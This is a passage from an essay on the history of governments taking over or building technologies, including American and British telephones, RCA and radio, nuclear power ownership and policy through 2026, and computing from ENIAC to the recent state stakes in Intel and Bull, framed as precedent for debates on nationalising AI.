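The unpopularity of federal control was the main reason the United States did not permanently nationalise its telephones, and that unpopularity was partly bad luck. The British Post Office took over telephones in peacetime and soon cut prices. Burleson took over American telephones during the worst inflation in decades and raised rates, as private companies would also have had to do. But voters could not see what private owners would have charged, and the congressman who had sponsored the takeover publicly apologised for it. After that, no proposal to nationalise American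 telephones came close to succeeding.

The episode gives the ratchet theory some support, though in a form Higgs might not have expected. The government gave up its power to run the wires, but the installation charge survived, as did the practice of charging everyone the same rate for a given distance, which made city customers subsidise rural ones. Most of what lasted benefited AT&T or its rural customers rather than federal officials.

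### Radio and the founding of RCA

The US government took over radio much faster. The Radio Act of 1912 already allowed the President to close or seize stations in wartime, and Wilson used this power on the day the country entered the war. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations into its network and closed the rest. It also ordered amateurs to take down their antennas and seal their equipment.

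Government control solved a patent problem that the radio industry had failed to solve itself. AT&T, General Electric, the American Marconi Company and others held patents on parts of the best equipment, and each could stop the others from making it. The Navy promised to protect its suppliers from patent claims, so they could use the best designs regardless of who owned them.

The Navy had asked Congress for control of radio before the war. Ten days after the armistice, its supporters in Congress introduced a bill to make that control permanent, with Wilson's support. The bill failed mostly because of opposition to the Navy rather than anything about the technology. The Navy had offended companies and amateurs alike, and the Army, the Post Office and the Commerce Department all wanted radio for themselves. Members of Congress were also furious that the Navy had bought radio companies without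 telling them, and one called for the impeachment of the Secretary of the Navy. A second attempt, in July 1919, met the same opposition.

The Navy still did not want to hand the stations back to American Marconi, which it believed British interests controlled. It approached General Electric, which set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919. American Marconi transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares. RCA's charter allowed only US citizens to serve as directors and limited foreigners to 20% of the stock. RCA, General Electric and AT&T then agreed to share their patents.

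The Navy had lost the vote but got much of what it wanted, a strong radio company under American control. Ownership rules and a friendly private monopoly cost it nothing and needed no act of Congress. This fits the theory of incomplete contracts reasonably well, because the Navy's most important requirement, that foreigners should not control the company, was simple enough to write into a charter.

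British broadcasting moved from private to public ownership in the 1920s. Radio manufacturers founded the British Broadcasting Company in 1922 under a Post Office licence. When the licence ran out at the end of 1926, the government replaced the company with a public corporation, the BBC, and repaid the shareholders what they had invested. John Reith, who had managed the company, stayed on to run the corporation. France let private stations operate beside public ones until the Second World War and made broadcasting a state monopoly in 1945. In the United States, hundreds of private stations were on the air by the end of 1922, and RCA launched a national network, NBC, in 1926.

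### War, state agencies and technical change

| Takeover | Immediate trigger | Main advocate inside the state | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| British telegraphs, 1870 | Joint price rise and a press campaign | Post Office | Over a century |
| British telephones, 1912 | End of the company's licence | Post Office | 72 years |
| US radio, 1917 | Declaration of war | Navy | About three years |
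| US telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | Threat of a wartime strike | Post Office | One year |
| British broadcasting, 1927 | End of the company's licence | Post Office | Still public |

War made takeovers quick and easy to start, but all the lasting ones in the table began in peacetime. One reason may be how governments took over. Britain bought out the private companies, which left no owners to ask for the property back. In the United States, AT&T kept its shareholders, managers and lawyers, who were ready to lobby for its return as soon as the war ended. A wartime government that takes only operating control avoids the cost of buying the firms, but it leaves its strongest opponents in place.

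Each takeover had an advocate in an existing state agency that wanted to expand. Such an agency can keep a proposal alive for decades and have a plan ready when an opportunity comes, but it cannot create the opportunity. The American Post Office wanted the telegraph as early as the British one did, yet waited more than seventy years for it. An agency's legal powers seem to matter more than its ambition. After 1880 the British Post Office could wait for licences to expire, whereas the American Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, needed a new law and a war. Rivalry between agencies can also block a takeover, as it did when the Navy sought control of radio.

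Rapid technical change led to the British telegraph monopoly being extended to the telephone in 1880, but a century later it helped to undermine the case for a single telephone network. Janson and Yoo argue that government operation works best when technology is stable and the network needs little new investment. Wallsten's finding that state monopolies supplied fewer telephones is consistent with that. Despite this poor performance, most European governments kept their telephone systems for another seventy years or more. Rapid technical change may be a good reason for a government not to take over an industry, but in these cases it was seldom enough to make a government give one up.

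## Case history: nuclear power

Telegraphs and telephones were working businesses before governments took them over, but nuclear power was not. When the US Army took charge of atomic research in 1942, nobody had built a reactor. Governments built the nuclear industry themselves rather than taking it over, although people who believe that states always absorb powerful technologies often cite it as an example, as Ellul did when he called it "unthinkable" to leave nuclear energy in private hands. Most of the history of nuclear power is about how far governments later let private firms in.

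### Before the Manhattan Project

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split. He wanted to keep the idea secret and offered it to the War Office, which saw no need for secrecy. He then persuaded the Admiralty to accept the patent in 1936.

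In May 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie and three colleagues filed patents on reactors and on a uranium bomb. They assigned the patents to a public research fund and negotiated over their development with Union Minière, a Belgian company that mined uranium in the Congo. The company supplied several tonnes of uranium oxide, but the German invasion of 1940 ended the work in Paris. Of the prewar nuclear projects, this came closest to a commercial venture, although a state body held the patents.

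Private companies already mined uranium ore, mainly for the radium in it. Union Minière shipped more than 1,000 tonnes of ore to New York in 1940 and later sold it to the US Army. Canada's government went further with Eldorado, a private company that mined and refined uranium. The government secretly bought shares in 1942, then expropriated the company in January 1944 and paid the shareholders. Although this was clearly a takeover, it was of a mining company in wartime rather than of nuclear power.

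### Private firms in state-owned plants

The Manhattan Project, the US programme to build an atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion. The Army hired companies to design and run the main plants, but it owned the plants and the material they produced. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. Critics in Congress had accused the company of profiteering from the First World War, so it accepted a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, though it insisted that the government cover any losses. Union Carbide ran a uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, and the same process can make reactor fuel or material for a bomb.

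DuPont left Hanford in 1946 and General Electric replaced it, while the government kept the reactors. In the model by Hart and colleagues, ownership matters partly because a state owner can replace a manager without losing the asset, as the Army could at Hanford from the start.

| Part of the technology | Who developed it | What the state did | Takeover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early patents | Scientists, mostly at universities and public laboratories | Acquired some and cancelled others | Only of particular inventions |
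| Canadian uranium | A private company | Expropriated the company in 1944 | Yes |
| US bomb plants | Firms working for the Army | Owned them from the start | No |
| US power reactors | The state and its contractors, then private firms as well | Licensed private owners from 1954 | No |

The Manhattan Project did not take over an existing industry. This makes it a poor precedent for an AI "Manhattan Project", because private companies have already built the leading AI systems.

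### Soldiers or civilians

When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would control the Army's plants. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May–Johnson bill, which would have allowed serving officers to run a powerful atomic commission. Szilard and many other scientists lobbied against it, partly because they feared its secrecy rules. Senator Brien McMahon then proposed a commission of full-time civilians.

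News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada helped the military's supporters in early 1946, and the Senate gave the armed forces a formal role in McMahon's bill. Under the final version, the President appointed five civilian commissioners and the Senate confirmed them. A Military Liaison Committee could object to their decisions on military matters through the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and the President made the final decision.

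Neither bill would have given the plants to private companies, so the main dispute was over which part of the state should own them. Business interests and their allies in Congress objected more to the limits on patents, which some members of the House called socialist. The House voted to remove those limits, but most of them survived in the final law.

### What the 1946 Act did

The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 prohibited private enterprise in most of the nuclear field, although it listed "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims.

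The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) became the sole owner of all facilities for producing plutonium and enriched uranium, known as fissionable material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. The AEC could hire companies to run its plants, but they had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract without permission.

The AEC also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any that a private laboratory later made with its own money. The AEC would compensate the laboratory and might let it keep and use the material. Uranium ore could remain in private hands, but transferring it after mining required a licence, and the AEC could requisition supplies.

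These rules made a private nuclear power station impossible. The Act appeared to allow commercial uses of atomic energy under licence, but it barred the AEC from licensing any activity that also produced fissionable material, such as running a uranium-fuelled power reactor, which makes plutonium.

Congress cancelled existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and banned new patents on them. Anyone who made an invention useful for either purpose had to report it to the AEC, usually within 60 days. Inventors could still patent other uses of atomic energy, but the AEC could make them license those patents to others for a reasonable royalty.

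The Act's secrecy rules went further still. They defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, unless the AEC had cleared it for publication. They made no exception for ideas that a private person developed without government money or secret documents. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Passing on restricted data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

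The government tested this principle in 1979, when it obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb that a journalist had written largely from public sources. It dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the principle was constitutional.

The Act did provide for compensation. An owner who thought the AEC's offer was too low could take half of it and sue for more. Enrico Fermi and his Italian colleagues had patented a way of slowing neutrons to make them more effective, and in 1953 the US government paid $300,000 for using it.

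The AEC took charge on 1 January 1947. It inherited about 4,000 civilian government workers and nearly 38,000 employees of contractors, so private firms still did most of the work. Like Britain's Telegraph Act of 1869, the US law reserved future business for the state. Unlike Britain, the United States had almost no existing industry to buy out first.

### How private firms got in

In August 1954, the U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which let private companies build and own reactors under licence. President Eisenhower wanted private firms to develop nuclear power, and supporters of the change worried that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead. The government still owned the fuel and leased it to the companies.

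Few companies hurried to build nuclear power plants. In 1956 the Senate passed a bill directing the AEC to build several large power reactors itself. The House rejected it by 203 votes to 191. If seven members had voted the other way, the United States might have had a substantial number of federal nuclear power stations.

The risk of an accident was one of the main obstacles. Insurers offered at most about $60 million of cover per reactor. A 1957 AEC study estimated that a very severe accident might kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Westinghouse and General Electric, the leading reactor makers, told Congress that they could not stake their companies on such a risk.

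Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for one accident at $560 million. Private insurance covered the first $60 million and the government promised the other $500 million. In the AEC's worst case, victims could have recovered only 8% of the property damage unless Congress approved more money. Starting in 1975, Congress gradually replaced the government's share with a requirement that all reactor owners contribute after an accident at any plant. By 2024 the arrangement covered about $16 billion. The cap subsidizes the owners, because they do not pay for insurance against larger losses, but it leaves them in charge of their reactors.

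In 1964 Congress allowed private ownership of nuclear fuel. According to a note in the U.S. Code, the change did not reduce the government's existing powers to regulate nuclear material. Private ownership became compulsory for power companies in the early 1970s, when the AEC stopped leasing fuel to them.

Enrichment stayed in government hands much longer. Congress moved the business into a government corporation in the 1990s and sold it to private investors in 1998 for about $1.9 billion. The government kept its old enrichment plants and leased them to the new company, which closed the last one in 2013 and went bankrupt in 2014. The country's only large commercial enrichment plant then belonged to Urenco, a European company in which the British and Dutch governments each own a third. A US official has since put the government's investment in new enrichment capacity at about $3 billion (Park,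 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

### Who owns the reactors

The United States has 94 commercial reactors, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026). Public bodies own and run nine of them. Seven belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, and the other two belong to public power agencies in Nebraska and Washington State. Private companies run nearly all the rest, although towns and customer-owned co-operatives hold shares in some.

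| Country | Working reactors | Main owners |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 94 | Private companies, with nine reactors in public hands |
| France | 57 | EDF, which the French state wholly owns |
| Britain | 9 | EDF (80%) and Centrica, a private company (20%) |

France and the United States use very similar reactors, but the state owns all of them in France, while private companies own most of them in the United States. France nationalised most of its electricity industry in 1946 and put it under one company, Électricité de France (EDF). After the oil shock of 1973, the government told EDF to build reactors quickly, and most of the fleet followed designs that a French manufacturer had licensed from Westinghouse. Who already owned the power companies explains the difference between the two countries much better than technology does. Similarly, countries with state telegraphs tended to end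 up with state telephones.

The French government began selling a minority of EDF's shares in 2005 but kept about 84%. In 2022 corrosion shut many reactors, the government limited what EDF could charge, and the company lost €17.9 billion. The government bought the remaining shares for about €9.7 billion, completing the purchase in June 2023. The state had controlled EDF throughout, although newspapers called the purchase a renationalisation. Full ownership made it easier to finance new reactors because the government no longer had to satisfy minority shareholders.

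Britain's first large nuclear station, Calder Hall, opened in 1956 and made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity. Groups of private manufacturers then built further stations for state electricity boards, which owned and ran them. When Margaret Thatcher's government prepared to sell the electricity industry, investors could not tell how much it would cost to dismantle old reactors and deal with their waste. Ministers withdrew the nuclear stations from the sale in 1989.

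In 1996 the British government sold the eight newer stations to private shareholders as British Energy for about £1.4 billion and kept the oldest ones, which had the largest clean-up costs. Electricity prices then fell, and by September 2002 British Energy was close to insolvency. The government lent it money and took on many of its long-term liabilities in return for a share of its cash flow. EDF, which is controlled by the French state, bought the company in 2009. In 2025 the British government took a 44.9% stake in Sizewell C, a new station.

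### The Westinghouse arrangement

Westinghouse has had several owners, including a British state-owned company from 1999 to 2006. Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017 after losing heavily on US reactor projects. Brookfield, a Canadian-founded investment firm, and Cameco, a Canadian uranium company, now own it. Cameco partly descends from Eldorado, which Canada expropriated in 1944 and later privatised.

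Brookfield's *At least $80 billion to construct new Westinghouse nuclear power reactors* (2025) announced a partnership with the US government on 28 October 2025. The government agreed to arrange financing and help with permits for at least $80 billion of new reactors. In return, according to Cameco, it would receive 20% of any cash that Westinghouse paid its owners beyond the first $17.5 billion. It gains the right to this share only after making a final investment decision and signing agreements to complete reactors worth at least $80 billion.

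If the government meets those conditions by January 2029, and Westinghouse could then be worth at least $30 billion on the stock market, it may require the owners to float the company. Its profit share would then become a warrant, a right to buy shares within five years. For a company worth V billion dollars, the warrant would cover shares worth

0.2 × (V − 17.5) billion dollars.

At a value of $30 billion, that is $2.5 billion of shares, or about 8% of the company. At $60 billion, it is $8.5 billion, or about 14%. The percentage approaches 20% as the value rises but never reaches it.

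The arrangement is therefore not a takeover. Forcing Westinghouse to go public would override its owners on one important decision, but under the published terms they would still run the company. The government's main leverage is more likely to come from financing the orders Westinghouse needs. According to Latitude Media, it remained unclear how and when the government would spend the $80 billion.

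Three weeks later Carl Coe, an Energy Department official, went further and said the US government planned to buy and own as many as ten large reactors, possibly with Japanese money, according to Bloomberg's *US to Own Nuclear Reactors Paid for by Japan Investment Fund* (2025). He said governments should normally stay out of private markets, but "this is a national emergency" (The Japan Times, 2025). Even this plan would have been state construction rather than a takeover, as when governments added new lines to private railway networks.

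By the following summer the Energy Department was backing a different plan for ten reactors. It offered $17.5 billion in conditional loans for components that take a long time to make (Department of Energy, 2026). Westinghouse and a power company would jointly own each of five projects, and each partner would have to put in $500 million before drawing on the loans. An official told S&P Global that the first construction could begin in about five years, with power in the mid-2030s.

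On 1 October 2026 the US Commerce Department outlined a $120 billion framework with South Korea for eight reactors, six of them designed by Westinghouse. The first two would be built on federal land, and Korean companies would buy a "significant minority" stake in Westinghouse, according to World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026). The framework is non-binding, and the two governments had not settled the sites, schedules or commercial terms.

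Meanwhile, Westinghouse's owners had begun preparing an IPO themselves. They filed confidential papers in July (World Nuclear News, *Cameco announces IPO plan for Westinghouse*, 2026), but the company was still private in late October. *Korea mulls acquiring Westinghouse stake in US investment package* (Ko, 2026) cites experts who thought voting rights and governance would matter most in any Korean investment. The same is true of the US government's interest, since a warrant for 8% of the shares would matter much more if it came with a veto over exports or reactor designs.

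### Did state monopoly slow nuclear power?

Some opponents of nationalising AI blame the AEC for holding back cheap electricity. The technology site OODA Loop summarises an opinion article arguing that the AEC put weapons before power stations, and that civil nuclear energy could otherwise have cut the cost of electricity to nearly zero.

The first half of this argument is well founded. From 1946 to 1954 the law prevented any US company from owning a power reactor, and most of the AEC's money went on weapons. Secrecy may have done more harm than state ownership, because engineers outside the programme could not study what the government had learned about reactors, and companies needed that knowledge to plan power stations.

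The claim about nearly free electricity is much weaker. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the station, and fuel is a small part. Private ownership has not made construction cheap, and US power companies cancelled about half the reactors they ordered.

State programmes were also the first to generate nuclear electricity. An AEC experimental reactor lit a few bulbs in 1951, a small Soviet station supplied a grid in 1954, and Calder Hall followed in 1956. Private companies would not necessarily have been slower, since no government had yet given them a fair chance. The AEC's military work also helped civil power directly. Westinghouse developed its reactor design for Navy submarines, and most of the world's nuclear stations now use that type. A critic could argue that the Navy's needs led power companies to settle on one design before they had properly tried the others.

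Critics of state ownership have a harder time explaining France, where a state monopoly raised the nuclear share of electricity from under 10% in 1974 to about 75% in 1990, faster than any large country with private reactors. Some of that success came from ordering many copies of a few designs, which a single owner could do more easily than dozens of separate US companies.

Defenders of the state's role reply that no private firm would have taken on the risk. DuPont's demand for indemnity and the failed British sale of 1989 support their argument. So does the case of TEPCO, the private company that owned the Fukushima reactors and had unlimited liability for accidents. It could not pay for the 2011 disaster, so the Japanese government took it over in 2012, acquiring just over half the voting rights.

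Even so, this argument explains public support better than public ownership. US companies built reactors once Congress capped their liability, and AEC subsidies helped with the early ones. The companies asked the government to carry part of the risk, not to run the plants. A government can cover the worst losses by contract or statute and leave everything else to private owners, although it then has less control over the choices that make such losses likely.

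### Weapons and electricity

Governments everywhere have kept control of nuclear weapons. In the United States, private contractors still run many of the laboratories and factories, but the federal government owns the warheads and the material in them. Under *42 USC 2061*, it is also still the exclusive owner of production facilities, except for certain research facilities, those it has licensed and a few others.

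Cost does not explain this division. Two recent reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, roughly as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation. A private company owned the largest share and co-operatives and towns owned the rest, although the federal government guaranteed about $12 billion of their loans. Ellul's argument from cost implies that the state would have controlled both Vogtle and the Manhattan Project.

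A better guide is how easily someone could use each part of the technology to make a bomb. The US government gave up its monopoly on owning power reactors in 1954 and on owning their fuel in 1964, but it did not sell its enrichment business until 1998, and it has never let private companies own the weapons. Hart and colleagues' case for private weapons production leaves out the danger that a private owner might lose, sell or misuse the weapon. A government can usually manage that danger for a fighter aircraft through export rules and security checks, but a single failure with a nuclear warhead could be catastrophic, and no compensation from the owner could make up for it.

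## Case history: large computers and computer networks

The US government paid for many of the first large computers, as it had for the first reactors, and its armed forces came to depend on both. Early computers were expensive and had mainly military uses, so by Ellul's reasoning they were strong candidates for state ownership. But Congress never reserved computers for the state as it had reserved reactors, and private companies went on making, owning and selling them.

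### Military money and private makers

Engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables for the US Army. It cost nearly $500,000. The Army owned ENIAC, but J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, who led its design, kept the patent rights. They left the university in 1946 and started a company, which the office-machine maker Remington Rand bought in 1950. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cancelled patents on making fissionable material, but no law did the same for computers.

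SAGE, a far larger US Air Force system, used computers to combine radar reports of approaching aircraft and direct fighters towards them. According to The Computer Museum History Center's *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* (1998), contractors finished the last of 22 command centres in 1963, and each centre had more than 49,000 vacuum tubes and used three megawatts of power. *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes* puts the cost at $8 billion, while the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* gives more than $10 billion. I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #9* says the figures differ because nobody published an official total, and estimates that SAGE cost about three times as much as the Manhattan Project. Much of the money went on radars, buildings and communications rather than computers.

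IBM supplied SAGE's computers and, at the peak, had 7,000 employees working on the project. IBM reports that SAGE brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Noble, citing a 1983 history, attributes over half of IBM's computing revenue in the 1950s to Air Force contracts. IBM was less dependent on the state than these figures suggest, because it still earned most of its money from punched-card machines for businesses.

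SAGE gave IBM a lead over its competitors. History of Computer Communications, an online history, explains that working on SAGE led IBM to build factories and train thousands of people before other companies did. IBM then applied what it had learned to its commercial computers and to Sabre, an airline reservation system.

The Air Force could decide what SAGE had to do, choose the suppliers and pay for research that no company would have funded alone, all without owning IBM. The model by Hart and colleagues favours buying from private firms when a government can specify what it wants and innovation matters, and both conditions held for SAGE. Computers, even badly made ones, were also much less dangerous in private hands than nuclear warheads.

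The government's influence as a buyer declined as other customers appeared. In 1962 the government bought nearly all the integrated circuits that American firms made, but by 1968 its share had fallen below 40%. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, continued to shape the technology by funding university laboratories, which were free to publish most of their results.

IBM had about 70% of the US computer market in the 1960s. The government used competition law to limit IBM's power, although Engels might have expected a state takeover. In a 1956 settlement, IBM agreed to sell its machines as well as rent them out, and in 1969 the government sued to break up the company. The government dropped the case in 1982, after smaller computers had weakened IBM's position.

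### The computer utility

In the 1960s many experts expected computing to become a public utility. Engineers had developed timesharing, which let many people use one computer at once from separate terminals. The economist Manley Irwin predicted in 1966 that data centres would sell computing power to the public within a decade, in a way "somewhat analogous to today's distribution of electricity". History of Computer Communications also records General Electric's forecast that 75% of all computers would support timesharing by 1970.

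In the United States, a utility was usually a private company whose prices were controlled by a public commission, so most of these forecasts implied regulation rather than a takeover. The state went further in Britain, which had nationalised its electricity industry. A 1967 law allowed the Post Office to sell data processing, but without the kind of monopoly it had been given when it expanded into earlier technologies.

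The economic case for a computer utility rested on Grosch's law. In 1950, Herbert Grosch, an astronomer who had moved into computing, noticed a relationship between the speed and cost of computers. He wrote in 1953 that a computer had to be a hundred times faster to make a calculation ten times cheaper, a statement reproduced in Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025).

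If a computer with power P costs C, each dollar buys P/C of power. Grosch's rule makes P/C proportional to the square root of P, so C must also be proportional to the square root of P. Squaring both sides gives

P = kC²

where k is a constant that rises as technology improves. Doubling the price therefore buys four times the power and halves the cost of each unit. The table assumes that $1 million buys one unit.

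| Price of computer | Units of power | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| $2 million | 4 | $500,000 |
| $10 million | 100 | $100,000 |

Suppose a country needs 100 units of computing power. Under Grosch's law, if one giant computer supplied all of it for $10 million, two computers of 50 units each would cost $14.1 million, and a hundred small ones would cost $100 million. Computing would then be a natural monopoly, because a single machine could meet the whole demand at the lowest cost. The extra cost of a second telephone network matters less as the number of customers grows, but splitting the work between two equal computers would cost 41% more at any scale.

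Shape of Code finds that data on computers from 1953 to 1961 fit the law fairly well. But customers saw prices rather than costs, and IBM was dominant enough to set prices that made large machines look like a bargain. The law also left out the cost of connecting distant users. Lee Selwyn's *Economies of Scale in Computer Use*, a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined whether such economies existed in practice and what they might mean for regulation.

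### How small computers ended the argument

In 1965 the Digital Equipment Corporation began selling the PDP-8, a minicomputer that cost $18,000 when large computers cost millions. A laboratory or factory could buy one for a single job instead of waiting for time on a shared machine. In 1971 Intel introduced its first commercial microprocessor, a processor on a single chip. Manufacturers could spread the cost of designing such a chip over millions of copies, which they could never do with a large computer. Savings from scale now came from making many processors rather than bigger computers.

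Statistical studies began to show the change in the 1980s. Ein-Dor's *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) found that the law held among computers of similar size but not between size groups. A buyer comparing two mainframes might still save money by choosing the larger one, but those savings no longer justified replacing many small computers with a mainframe. Mendelson's *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) found constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the power cost about twice as much. In that case, one supplier has no cost advantage over two, and there is no longer a natural monopoly.

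Grosch disagreed. In *Grosch's Law Revisited*, published in Computerwoche, he argued that a $5,000 desktop computer could do little real work until its owner added disks, printers and software, and that these additions restored the advantage of large systems. He was right that the processor was only part of the cost, but small computers could share printers and disks over a local network, and companies could sell the same software to millions of people. According to Gordon Bell's *Bell's Law of Computer Classes* (2007), microprocessor systems began replacing older kinds of computer in the mid-1980s.

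This history is clearer evidence against the prediction of a computer utility than against Ellul. He expected rising costs to force out private owners, but the cost of computing fell, so most users never faced that pressure. Chip factories are a better test of his prediction because their cost rose, from a few million dollars in the early 1970s to well over $10 billion for a leading one now. Private investors still pay most of this, although governments have helped. Taiwan's government put up nearly half the original capital of the chipmaker TSMC in 1987, then sold most of its shares as the company grew.

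Something like the computer utility did arrive after 2006, when Amazon and other companies began renting out computing power over the internet. Their data centres, including those now used for AI, are larger than anything Irwin could have seen. But several private companies compete in this business, because each can expand its capacity by adding more of the same chips.

### The Computer Inquiries

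By 1966 American companies were connecting computers to telephone lines, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to decide whether that brought computing under telephone regulation. It held three proceedings, known as the Computer Inquiries.

The FCC's first Computer Inquiry ended in 1971. The FCC decided not to regulate data processing but required large telephone companies that wanted to sell it to do so through separate companies. Without this separation, a telephone company could have used its monopoly profits to undercut independent computer firms, or given them worse lines. AT&T could not enter the business at all, because it had agreed in a 1956 antitrust settlement to stay out of unregulated markets.

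Many services mixed communication with processing, and the FCC struggled to classify them one by one. In its second inquiry, decided in 1980, it adopted a simpler distinction. Moving a customer's information unchanged was a "basic" service, which the FCC would regulate. Anything that altered or stored the information, or let the customer interact with it, was an "enhanced" service, which anyone could sell without the FCC's permission. In its third inquiry, in 1986, the FCC replaced the requirement for separate companies with rules on equal access to the telephone network.

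The FCC made the opposite choice from the British court that had extended the Post Office's telegraph monopoly to telephones. It used its power over telephone companies to keep them from dominating computing, and online services could then grow on regulated telephone lines without their own licences. A monopoly in one technology therefore does not always extend to the next, because regulators or courts can limit it.

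### From ARPANET to the commercial internet

Computer networks moved from government toward private control, the opposite of the telegraph. ARPA paid for ARPANET, which connected its first two computers in 1969 over lines leased from AT&T. According to Larry Roberts, who managed the project, ARPA offered the network to AT&T a few years later, but the company declined. A military communications agency took over running the network in 1975. ARPANET shut down in 1990, after a civilian network had replaced it for most researchers.

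That network was NSFNET, which the National Science Foundation (NSF) set up in 1985 to give university researchers access to five supercomputer sites (Kende 2015, *Happy Birthday, Backbone*). The NSF paid for the network's central lines, or backbone, but a consortium of Michigan universities called Merit ran them with help from IBM and the telephone company MCI. The number of connected networks grew from 217 in July 1988 to more than 50,000 in April 1995, according to O'Reilly's *The Internet Today*.

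The NSF's rules barred most commercial traffic from the backbone, so companies built their own networks and in 1991 began exchanging traffic directly. The NSF then decided to withdraw. *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (Harris and Gerich, 1996) describes a draft plan in 1992 and a formal call for bids in May 1993. Early in 1994 the NSF chose Sprint, MFS Datanet and Bellcore to run points where commercial networks could exchange traffic. It also chose Merit and a University of Southern California institute to coordinate the routes between networks. These arrangements let customers of different companies reach each other without a central backbone, and the NSF switched off its own on 30 April 1995.

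The NSF stopped buying network service from private operators; it did not sell the network to private owners. Researchers still needed very fast connections, so the NSF gave MCI a $50 million contract for a smaller research network. Cybertelecom (2017) points out that contractors used what they had learned on NSFNET to become leading commercial carriers.

Privatisation was not inevitable, though O'Reilly considers it so because so many users were already pursuing commercial interests. The NSF could have charged companies to use the backbone, and many European governments still ran telephone monopolies. But the NSF was a research agency that did not want to run a communications business, unlike the Post Offices that had campaigned to run telegraphs and telephones. Private operators also had the equipment and skills already. The US government kept one important role, formal oversight of the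 internet's central directory of names and addresses, until 2016.

### ICL and Bull

European governments worried more about having to buy all their computers from Americans than about controlling the machines. In 1968 the British government backed a merger that created International Computers Limited (ICL). The government provided £17 million, mostly in research grants, and received 10.5% of the shares. Government departments also bought ICL's large computers without asking competitors to bid.

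The Labour government later raised the state's stake in ICL to about a quarter. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives sold it in December 1979, but by early 1981 ICL was close to collapse, and the government guaranteed £200 million of its loans. A new chairman and managing director soon took charge, with strong encouragement from ministers. The government arguably had more influence over ICL in 1981 than it had as a shareholder in 1978.

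France's main computer maker, Bull, ran short of money, and in 1964 General Electric bought a stake and soon gained control. Around the same time, the US government held up exports of large computers that France wanted for its nuclear weapons programme. President de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry. The plan created a new company, CII, which received subsidies and purchase orders from the state but belonged to private French firms. CII never earned enough to survive on its own, and in 1976 it merged with Bull, which by then belonged partly to the American company Honeywell.

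François Mitterrand's Socialist government nationalised the merged company in 1982 and negotiated a cut in Honeywell's stake from 47% to about 20%. France had needed computers for its nuclear weapons at least as much in 1966, but de Gaulle had left the industry in private hands. The takeover followed a change of government rather than a change in technology, which is evidence against Ellul's view that doctrine matters little.

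Bull made profits in the mid-1980s but lost 6.8 billion francs in 1990. The state put in more than 11 billion francs of new capital in 1993 and 1994, then gave up its majority stake over the next few years. Atos, a private French technology company, bought Bull in 2014.

State ownership may have made Bull's losses worse by keeping the company going after private owners would have cut back. But smaller computers were hurting nearly every mainframe maker, and IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993. ICL also lost its independence under private ownership, when the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of it in 1990. Japan's government had restricted imports, helped to finance computer rentals and paid for joint research, while leaving Fujitsu and its rivals in private hands. Japan's success suggests that Britain and France could have supported a national industry without buying shares, although Japan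 also had large electronics companies that could pay for years of losses.

### Intel in 2025 and Bull again in 2026

The US and French governments have recently returned as shareholders in computing companies, on very different terms.

| | Intel, August 2025 | Bull, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State's share | 9.9%, plus a conditional right to about 5% more | 100% |
| What the state provided | $8.9 billion, from grants it had already awarded | Up to €404 million, of which €104 million depends on later events |
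| Power over directors | Must vote for the board's nominees | Can choose them |
| Takeover? | No | Yes |

Intel had lost nearly $19 billion in 2024, OPB reports. Richard Paisner, a shareholder suing Intel's directors and the Commerce Department, explains in *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) that Intel's main grant paid out only as the company completed its factories, and that the government could withhold money if Intel missed deadlines. Intel's official notice of the deal, *Form 8-K* (2025), states that the new agreement released Intel from its obligations under that grant as far as the law allowed. The government therefore gave up some direct control over how Intel spent the money in return for shares with restricted votes.

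Under the agreement, the Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would breach the agreement, make it hard for Intel to comply, or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the US government. That last exception is vague enough to cause disputes. Paisner objects that the arrangement protects the directors from other shareholders, and argues that no law allows the government to acquire the stock. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration might find the deal unauthorised.

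The government's conditional right to buy more shares may influence Intel more than the government's votes do. If Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) valued the government's 433.3 million shares at about $24 billion in early November 2026, or roughly $55 a share. At that price, the right would be worth about $8.5 billion, largely at the expense of other shareholders. That would give Intel a strong reason not to sell the foundry business, though it still could.

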